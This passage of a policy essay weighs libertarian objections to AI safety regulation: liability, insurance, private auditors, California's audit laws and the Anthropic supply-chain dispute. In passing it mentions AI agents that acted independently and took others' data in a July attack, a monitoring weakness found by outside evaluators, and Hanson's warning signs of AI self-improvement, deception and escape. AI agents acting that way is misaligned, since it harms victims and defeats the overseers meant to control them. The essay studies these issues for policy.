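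The gap between the essay and the draft is a fair target. But Sacks had also called it capture when Anthropic supported a strong regulator in August. If asking for either strict or lenient rules proves capture, nothing Anthropic asks for could count against the charge. Under the standard that Carpenter and Moss propose, Sacks would have to explain which rule the public needs and how Anthropic's version departs from it. Hashim comes closer to meeting that standard because he compares the draft with a specific stronger bill. Even so, the draft was at most an attempt at capture that publicity interrupted. Congress had not passed it, and Anthropic promised to revise it after the backlash, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

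Carpenter and Moss think good design can limit capture, for instance by giving consumers a paid advocate inside the regulatory process and by bringing in experts who don't depend on the industry. Ramzanali and Lenhart similarly want a new public agency that would promote competition and enforce safety tests. An official with both duties would at least have to justify a rule that shut out small developers.

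### Exempting small developers

The most direct remedy is to exempt small firms. Amodei says in Kahn's report that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, usually by exempting firms whose revenue or training spending is below a threshold. Lawmakers have also based the threshold on computing power, most often setting it at 10^26 operations.

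That limit is high: a modern AI chip might manage about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A developer that can spend this much on a training run can also afford a $5 million compliance bill. But computing gets cheaper, and if the price of an operation halved every two years, the same run would cost about $35 million after four years. The rule would then begin to apply to much smaller companies unless lawmakers raised the limit. A revenue threshold avoids this problem, but it would exempt a well-funded start-up that had trained a dangerous model but hadn't sold anything.

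An exemption for start-ups may not remove the whole burden, because investors consider the rules a start-up will face once it grows. The French firms with 48 employees were also exempt, and they still innovated less. The effect should be small if the new duties cost little relative to the size of a firm at the threshold. For a firm with $500 million in revenue, duties costing $5 million would take 1 percent of revenue. A licence that could delay every new model by months would concern investors much more.

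Exemptions based on revenue also create a safety risk, because a firm's revenue isn't directly connected to what its model can do. A small developer might build on other people's research to make a dangerous model cheaply. Requiring simple tests for harmless models and demanding tests only for dangerous ones would protect small firms with less risk, but someone would still have to run the simple tests.

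### Models that anyone can download

Size thresholds do less for developers of open-weight models. These developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers and alter it. Once the weights are public, the company can't recall the model, watch for suspicious requests or block a customer. Other people can also remove the model's built-in safeguards. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

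A rule that applies equally to all developers can still amount to a ban on open weights if it requires them to monitor users or shut a model down on request. Critics of SB 1047 raised this problem, and its sponsors limited the shutdown duty to models still under the developer's control. But the final bill kept the original developer responsible for versions that others had modified cheaply. A test before release is fairer because an open-weight developer can pass it in the same way as anyone else.

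Losing open-weight models would hurt competition because they give start-ups an alternative to renting models from the largest companies. Ossowski says that open-weight models handle more than a third of the text that businesses process with AI. Sacks says the dispute is over whether AI is "too powerful to distribute" or "too powerful to centralize". Amodei replies that open weights only partly prevent concentration, because the models still need expensive computers. He says he nonetheless favours rules that leave room for open-weight models.

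The case for restricting a model's release depends on what it would let people do that they can't already do with models available for download. In October 2026 Meta published a version of its Muse Spark model, which scored 39 on a widely used index of general ability, while the best Chinese open-weight models scored 46, according to thezvi. Blocking Meta's release would probably have done little to stop a criminal, who could use the better Chinese models instead, unless Meta's was unusually good at something dangerous. The first open-weight model able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen would be a very different case, because nobody could withdraw it after release.

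A rule against publishing that model would still favour companies that keep their weights private. They could sell a model with the same abilities behind safeguards and monitoring, while an open-weight developer could not release its version. Lawmakers can keep this advantage small by restricting only models that fail tests for specific catastrophic abilities, and by making closed developers prove that their monitoring works.

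## Could courts, insurers and private auditors replace regulators?

Many libertarians prefer liability to prior approval, partly because it leaves no licensing agency for an industry to capture. Courts would punish carelessness, insurers would check on the companies they cover, and private auditors would supply the technical knowledge that judges lack. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when such a system prevents accidents, and large AI disasters don't meet several of the conditions.

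### Negligence and strict liability

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the theory and summarises it in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than a court thinks they should have. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts mostly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

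Suppose that a company spends x on safety, and that p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident that does harm h. The expected cost to society is

x + p(x) × h

Strict liability makes the company pay both parts, so it has reason to choose the x that makes the total smallest. Negligence leads to the same choice if the court sets its standard of care at that x, because the company will spend just enough to escape liability. In this made-up example, the accident would do $100 million of harm:

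| Spending on tests | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | $5 million | $5 million |
| $1 million | 2% | $2 million | $3 million |
| $3 million | 1.5% | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |

The company should spend $1 million on the tests, and both rules encourage it to. But suppose that, before these costs, the product is worth only $2 million to the company and nothing to anyone else. Under strict liability the company expects to pay $3 million, so it drops the product. Under negligence it pays $1 million for the tests and goes ahead, leaving strangers with an expected loss of $2 million.

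Shavell finds the same gap wherever a court would struggle to include some choice in its standard of care, and gives research and development as an example. A court can ask whether an AI developer tested its model properly, but is unlikely to ask whether it should have trained such a powerful model at all. This is a good economic argument for holding frontier developers strictly liable. Techno-optimists have a good reply in Nordhaus's finding that inventors keep very little of the value they create, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm would abandon some products whose benefits were many times greater than the damage.

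### When lawsuits work better than inspectors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell named four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the danger, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability lets companies choose their own precautions, so it suits dangers that companies understand better than officials do. AI developers usually know far more about their models than any agency does. But governments may know more about some dangers, such as which details would help someone build a biological weapon. Developers can also miss warning signs, as OpenAI's engineers did before the July attack on Hugging Face.

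The threat of a lawsuit also deters less if victims can't tell whom to sue. Hugging Face announced the break-in before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. A criminal who writes malicious software with an AI model may leave no sign of which model it was. In principle, a court can correct for this by dividing the harm by the probability that the injurer will have to pay, and awarding that amount as damages. The expected payment then equals the harm. If victims could trace one attack in four, for example, the developer in a traced case should pay four times the loss. But the victim must still prove that the developer caused the harm, which is difficult when several models, a criminal and a badly protected computer all contributed.

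Courts cost little until somebody gets hurt, while a regulator has to inspect harmless companies too. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, litigants' time and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Insurance compensates people much more cheaply, so he justifies liability mainly by the accidents it prevents. Libertarians who start from rights will disagree, since they think a wrongdoer owes compensation even when it is expensive to collect.

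A company's ability to pay matters most for disasters. Shavell's theory gives lawsuits a large role, but he concluded in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that society should directly constrain activities that create major health and environmental hazards. His *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) assumes that the regulator knows too little about each company's risks and that companies sometimes escape lawsuits or can't pay. Under those conditions, neither regulation nor liability alone produces the right amount of care, and using both is generally better. That supports safety rules for the most dangerous AI models, but it also means that complying with those rules should not automatically protect a developer from lawsuits.

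### A company worth less than the damage

Catastrophic risks are the one area where Dean Ball supports AI regulation, partly because no company could pay for the damage. In Hyperdimensional, he imagines somebody using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage, when the company is worth $800 billion. Even if a court awarded full damages, the victims could recover at most 16 cents on the dollar. They would probably get much less, because the company's value is largely expected profits, which would disappear after such a disaster.

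Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. The same logic applies to Ball's example. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safeguard costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points:

- Expected saving for society: 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion
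- Expected saving for the company: 0.001 × $800 billion = $0.8 billion

The safeguard would bring society a net gain of $3 billion, but the company would lose $1.2 billion by buying it, so it declines. A start-up worth $800 million would spend at most $0.8 million on the same protection. Strict liability is therefore weakest against small companies with dangerous models, and many AI safety laws also exempt these companies.

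A negligence rule can do better here, as Shavell's paper shows. Suppose that the safeguard reduces the chance of disaster from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and that a court would find any company without it negligent. Installing it then removes the company's entire expected liability of 0.003 × $800 billion, or $2.4 billion. That is more than the safeguard costs, so the company installs it. If the initial chance of disaster had been below 0.25 percent, the company would have declined again.

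This works only if the company knows in advance what a court will demand, and engineers haven't yet agreed on what counts as adequate care for frontier AI. Both rules also depend on what the company believes. Executives who sincerely think the chance of disaster is zero will see no reason to buy the safeguard, no matter how much a court might later order them to pay.

Shavell discusses other remedies. Courts could make shareholders or parent companies pay, which would put more money at stake but discourage people from investing in companies they can't supervise. The state could also imprison reckless executives. Criminal law can punish people who have no money left to lose, but prosecutors would usually have to prove more than an honest mistake.

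### Charging for near misses

No court could award damages for human extinction, because there would be no victims left to sue and no company left to pay. The prospect of such damages therefore gives nobody a reason to be careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts this, and argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should collect the money earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could plausibly have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk the developer took.

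Suppose that a system has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident costing $100 million and a 0.01 percent chance of causing Ball's $5 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $500 million. To make the developer bear that cost through the smaller accident, a court would have to add

$500 million ÷ 0.01 = $50 billion

to the ordinary damages. A company worth $800 billion could pay this, though it could never pay for the disaster itself. The scheme gives the developer a reason to prevent both, provided that the same precautions work against both.

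American law would have to change a great deal. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, a requirement that Weil would drop. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of punitive damages above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The punitive damages in this example are 500 times the ordinary damages. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would produce a tenfold error in the award.

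The economist Robin Hanson proposed a formula in 2023 that avoids estimating this probability. He doubts that an AI system will suddenly improve itself and escape its owners' control, an event its believers call "foom", but thinks the law could insure against it cheaply. The owner of a system that caused harm would owe

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, including that the system improved itself, deceived people or stole property, or that its owner monitored it negligently.

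Suppose M is $100 million, F is 4 and an accident does $10 million of harm. With no warning signs, the owner owes $110 million. The July attack could count as having three signs, since the agents acted independently and took other people's data, and a court might find that OpenAI had monitored them badly. Three signs would multiply the bill by 64, to about $7 billion. Judges are better at deciding whether a system deceived someone than at estimating the probability of extinction. But the choice of F is arbitrary, and because each extra sign quadruples the payment in this example, lawyers would fight hard over every one.

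Both schemes work only if the smaller accident comes first and victims learn about it. They also give companies a much stronger reason to hide near misses, so they would work best alongside a legal duty to report them. That duty would shift some of the work from the courts back to a public authority.

### What insurers can see

Another remedy is to require developers to buy liability insurance. If an insurer covered the whole loss and could tell whether a company had installed the safeguard in Ball's example, it could charge companies that had it $5 billion less a year. A company would then be willing to spend the $2 billion on the safeguard.

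Insurers would struggle to cover a $5 trillion loss. Property and casualty insurers in the United States together have roughly $1 trillion in capital, and they also need it for fires and car crashes. Compulsory insurance would therefore have to cap coverage far below the cost of the worst disasters. It could still cover the first several billion dollars, and an insurer with that much at stake would have reason to scrutinize the companies it insures.

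Insurance can also make a company less careful. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't check how well the utility trains its operators, better training won't lower the premium, and poor training no longer puts the utility's own $200 million at risk. The utility may therefore take less care than it would without insurance. An AI developer's most important precautions may be just as hard to see from outside. METR and Redwood Research found the weakness in OpenAI's monitoring only because the company let them examine it.

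Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, also warns that such requirements may keep out people who have little money but whose activities would be worthwhile. In AI, that would mean small developers and perhaps anyone who gives models away. Making every developer insure against a catastrophe could close the market as effectively as requiring a licence.

Insurers have so far been wary of AI. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude some AI claims from ordinary business policies. A few start-ups, such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sell insurance for AI agents together with safety standards and audits. Such policies can help with leaked data or a chatbot's expensive mistakes, which happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes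 to base premiums on.

### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem in 1957, when companies wouldn't build nuclear plants because insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act capped what the industry would have to pay. Each plant must now carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation for losses above that, but the companies wouldn't automatically owe it.

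Libertarians have long called the cap a subsidy, and by Shavell's logic they are right. A company that knows it won't pay for the worst outcome will build too many plants and may spend too little on safety. Defenders answer that victims get a guaranteed fund and can often collect damages without proving negligence, which may be worth more to them than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt utility.

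Japanese taxpayers had to step in after the Fukushima accident in 2011, even though the plant's owner, Tepco, had unlimited liability. The law at the time made Tepco strictly liable for all the damage from most nuclear accidents but required only ¥120 billion of insurance or other financial security. Compensation has since exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much. Tepco couldn't have paid that by itself, so the government advanced the money and took control of the company.

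The shared American fund also gave nuclear plant owners a reason to watch each other, since each might have to pay for another's accident. They had a further reason in that an accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. After Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced operators to inspect members' plants. Its ratings influence members' property insurance premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought this private body had improved safety but needed a public regulator behind it to deal with stubborn members.

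A similar fund for AI might encourage the few frontier developers to share warnings about dangerous behaviour. It would not be big enough to cover the disaster Ball describes, since five companies would each have to contribute $1 trillion. Nuclear power is also a strange model for replacing regulators, because American plants have both insurance and one of the strictest regulators of any industry.

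### Should juries judge how an AI works?

Opponents of AI regulation disagree about whether to rely on lawsuits instead. Thierer relies on them to address harms that occur. Sacks pointed to product liability as an alternative to new rules in his September dispute with Amodei, and ChinaTalk spent part of an episode discussing whether that would work. But Ball writes that he especially despises the idea of judges and juries second-guessing how other people design their algorithms, which he thinks is where American law is heading.

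In a typical American lawsuit over a defective design, the victim argues that the maker could have used a safer one at reasonable cost. The jury then has to compare the product with a hypothetical alternative, which isn't too hard for a ladder but is harder for an AI model. A safer model might refuse more of the dangerous requests but also more questions from doctors and security researchers. The jury sees the injured person in the courtroom but none of the users whom those refusals would have hurt. Critics accuse the FDA of the same error, and Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge applies to a jury at least as well as to an agency.

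Juries have one advantage over regulators, which is that they can study an accident that has already happened, while an agency writing rules in advance has to imagine every accident. Rogers's study of medical devices also gives Sacks some support, since it found no measurable rise in injuries when devices moved to lighter FDA rules that left their makers more exposed to lawsuits.

That evidence concerns products that hurt the patients who use them. The worst AI disasters would mostly hurt people who weren't using the product, often because a criminal was. American courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable for a crime committed with its product, and Congress has protected gun makers from most such suits since 2005. The victims of Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack might therefore be unable to recover even the $800 billion that the company was worth. Product liability is a reasonable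 way to deal with a faulty tutoring program, but it is poorly suited to the dangers that Amodei was writing about.

### Regulators that companies choose

Ball would instead put private institutions between the state and the AI laboratories, partly to stop the state from controlling AI itself. Underwriters Laboratories, a well-known example of private safety testing, began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in the 1890s with money from insurers. The insurers paid when buildings burned down, so they wanted honest tests. Fires were common, so a bad test would soon show up in their losses.

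Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a broader version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set a target, such as a maximum number of deaths per million miles for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators and require companies to hire one. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the target, and the government would revoke the licence of any that missed it.

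This is a clever response to Hayek, because officials would have to know what outcome they wanted but not how to get it. But it only works if the government can measure the outcome. A government can count crashes and drop a private regulator whose customers have too many. It can't do the same for risks such as extinction or an AI-designed pandemic, because ten years without one would not show which private regulators had been doing their jobs. Companies would have a strong incentive to pick the regulator with the fewest demands, and the government might not learn that the regulator was too lax until after a disaster.

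In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposed a voluntary system in which a developer could submit to the standards of a private body licensed by the government. In return, the developer would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If the private body did its work badly, the government could revoke its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

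The exchange would give companies a reason to accept outside supervision without a law forcing them to. It would also move decisions about design from juries to experts. But it would weaken the financial penalty companies face when a customer causes a catastrophe, which is the kind of disaster Ball fears. That is a good bargain if the certificate is hard to earn. If a lenient body issued the certificates, companies would avoid most of the lawsuits without facing demanding inspectors.

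### What California enacted

California considered a version of this idea and then removed the main incentive. An early version of SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. By June 2026, the bill instead directed a new state commission to write standards for auditors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September contains neither the presumption nor the commission. He signed it alongside AB 1405, a companion law about auditors' conduct.

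| | Early version of SB 813 | SB 813 as signed | AB 1405 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | Private bodies that certify AI models | An official designation for expert AI auditors | A public register of AI auditors |
| Deadline for the state | None in the bill's summary | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Register by 1 January 2029 |
| Does it make developers undergo an audit? | No | No | No |
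| Effect of a good audit in a lawsuit | Court presumes reasonable care | Court may consider the audit as evidence | None stated |

The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The chosen auditors will report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding sources.

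The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it the first law of its kind in the country and describes it as voluntary, meaning that no developer has to hire one of these auditors. Failing to meet a standard under the law doesn't create liability by itself. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury can consider a good audit and still find the developer negligent.

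This gives certified companies little that they didn't already have. American courts have long treated following good industry practice as evidence of care, but not as proof. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for cargoes that sank in a storm. It faulted them for having no working radios on the tugs, although most other tug owners didn't supply radios either. Keeping that rule for AI preserves the threat of lawsuits, as Shavell's model recommends. It also leaves companies with less reason to volunteer for an audit, since a victim's lawyers could use a bad result against them.

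AB 1405 is stricter, but only on auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 auditors must register before selling or carrying out an audit of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with California law. They may not assess systems they helped build or have interests that would impair their judgement. Individuals may not audit work they had significant responsibility for at the company within the previous 12 months, or look for a job there during the audit. An earlier version would have made auditors wait a year after an audit before taking a job there. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules instead.

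An auditor must describe the limits of its work and any evidence it couldn't get, which should make a superficial audit easier to recognise. But the law only requires the auditor to give its report to the company that paid for it, so the public may never see its findings. The state does publish the auditor's qualifications and procedures.

### Who pays the auditor

Credit rating agencies are the usual example of how private auditors can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them, and could switch to another agency if they disliked the rating. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its highest rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

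Libertarians often add that the government made this worse. Its rules let banks and pension funds treat highly rated securities as safe, so sellers needed a good rating even from an agency that nobody trusted. The same objection applies to some private schemes for AI, because if a certificate protects its owner from lawsuits, companies will want one whether or not it means anything. The final version of California's SB 813 is less exposed to this danger than the early version or Ball's plan.

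Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each chose and paid its own. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors reported 7 percent of factories over the legal limit for smoke particles, when the true figure was 59 percent. The economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

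The experiment suggests that private auditors can be honest if the company doesn't choose them and someone checks their work. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but a company can still pick its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. California could fix this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fee on developers, which wouldn't require a large new agency.

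Other states face the same choice. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Utah legislators are considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. At the same event in December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure. His members would have to undergo such audits, but the difficulty he raised is serious. In Gujarat, another engineer could check an audit by measuring the smoke from the same chimney, but engineers have no agreed way to measure whether a company can control its AI agents, so a second auditor would have trouble proving that the first had been too lenient.

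## Is state control of AI a greater danger than too little regulation?

Ball wants private institutions between the state and AI laboratories because he fears what officials would do with direct control. Many libertarians go further, arguing that a government able to inspect and halt AI developers would be more dangerous than most of the accidents it hoped to prevent.

### How safety rules could help a tyrant

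AI strengthens whoever controls it, and the state already has a monopoly on force. To oversee AI, officials need access to the best models and leverage over the companies that build them. The argument is that rules written to prevent a catastrophe could therefore give a later government the means to become tyrannical.

AI would plausibly make a tyrant stronger, because tyrants have always needed many people's help. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees and more than 150,000 informers for a population of 16 million, and any of them might have talked or refused an order. AI could do much of the watching instead. If a government recorded everything Americans say, at 16,000 words per person per day, it would have about 5.4 trillion words a day. If a small model could read a million words for 10 cents, reading them all would cost about $200 million a year, or roughly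 0.2 percent of what the United States spends on intelligence.

In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan thought past totalitarian states had two weaknesses that limited how long they could last. Their founders died and less committed successors relaxed the system, and people inside could see that life was better elsewhere. Technology could remove the first weakness through better surveillance or by keeping one leader alive much longer, and a world government would remove the second. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a worldwide totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of countries didn't fall, and 25 percent if it fell to one.

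The numbers are guesses, but they reflect Caplan's worry that a single government could replace independent countries. A national law on testing AI models would not reduce the number of countries. His argument is much stronger against a permanent worldwide ban, which somebody would have to enforce everywhere. Even so, a treaty between independent states would be less dangerous than a single government.

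The investor Peter Thiel gives a similar warning in religious terms. He told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in 2025 that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking about catastrophe constantly, and that fear of AI and other dangers could lead people to accept a one-world state. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, and Douthat asked whether his investments might give such a ruler tools. Thiel said he was not doing that. His warning is reasonable, because governments have often used emergencies to take new powers, but it is not evidence that the catastrophes are unlikely.

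The argument is weakest where it links oversight to state power. Governments can get advanced AI by buying it, without regulating anybody. How much power a safety rule adds depends on the rule. A licensing system adds more than a duty to publish a safety plan, because it gives officials a veto that they could trade for favours.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom has made the best-known argument that humanity might need much more state power to survive. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (good inventions) and grey ones (those with mixed effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

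His main example is "easy nukes". Suppose physicists had discovered that anyone could set off an atomic explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,200 people today.

Bostrom says the world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably stop people from acting in secret, no authority can reliably stop states, and people's motives vary so widely that some will always want to cause destruction. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless civilisation leaves that condition. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the police would have to prevent nearly every attack. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that AI monitors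 for suspicious behaviour. If weapons rewarded whichever country struck first, the world would need effective global governance.

Nick Bostrom attaches conditions to his argument that his critics often leave out. He doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks universal surveillance would make sense only against a weapon that almost anyone could make from ordinary materials. If the weapon required a rare material or a specialised laboratory, governments could monitor those instead. He accepts that these powers could produce a lasting despotism, and warns that even building a surveillance system to keep in reserve would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, he suggests designs that work only if several independent parties consent.

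Bostrom and Caplan would both have reason to prefer controls on a few dangerous facilities to controls on everybody. Training a frontier model still takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, so a government can supervise training without watching ordinary people. If anyone with a laptop could make a pathogen, a frightened public might accept far more intrusive policing. Libertarians therefore have a reason to support some regulation now, provided that it is limited to the data centres.

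### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government tried to punish an AI company for limiting what the state could do with its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that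 AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

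The department had a serious argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that an army faces uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. These are good reasons for the department to buy from another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help it do, but they don't justify forbidding an aircraft maker to use Claude for its payroll.

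The department had used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which reached opposite results. The table's second column draws on Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

| | California district court, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
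|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have bad intentions? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it reacted to the refusal of a contract term |
| Did skipping required procedures matter? | Yes | No, the error was harmless |
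| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The California judge found that the government's case rested on a four-page memo. The government's lawyers had already conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a suspicion of sabotage.

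According to Steptoe, the Washington majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The California court had considered what seem to be the same incidents and given them little weight. In its account, the refusal involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The statement about the operation was a remark by an unnamed executive, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. The California account of the facts is more convincing, but the Washington judges were deciding only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and they were applying a broader law.

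On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the department decided first and found its reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

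Until then, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but the California injunction still blocks the broader measures. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for businesses that rely on Claude. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* adds that a law usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to American firms whose terms the government dislikes.

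This is strong evidence for the libertarian fear of officials, but it counts against the claim that their power comes from safety rules. The department got its leverage as a customer, and no AI safety law was involved.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed an order on frontier models on 2 June. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a system with these parts:

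- Classified tests measure how good AI models are at cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait longer.
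- The government and the developer together choose which partners get early access.

Critics say this gives agencies discretion without fixed criteria or deadlines, and the text mostly supports them. The 30 days are a partial limit, but the order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, and developers can't read the threshold in advance. The order also says that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. Keeping the tests secret is reasonable because publishing them could help attackers and let companies train their models to pass, but that is no reason to leave out a deadline or an appeal.

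The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. This is weaker than it sounds, because the provision doesn't forbid such a licence and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary in form" but points to the process it creates for reviewing models before release. A comment in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that the fear of a voluntary system becoming mandatory remains, and that Sacks, who had delayed the order, lost in the end.

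Within weeks the government went beyond asking for volunteers, forcing Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models and OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Masnick (2026) in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, recalls that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz backed Trump in 2024 partly because they expected him to leave AI alone. He writes that they got a "much dumber and much worse version" of what they had accused Joe Biden of planning, and then said nothing about it. He concludes that they only ever wanted access and power, but their silence doesn't prove that.

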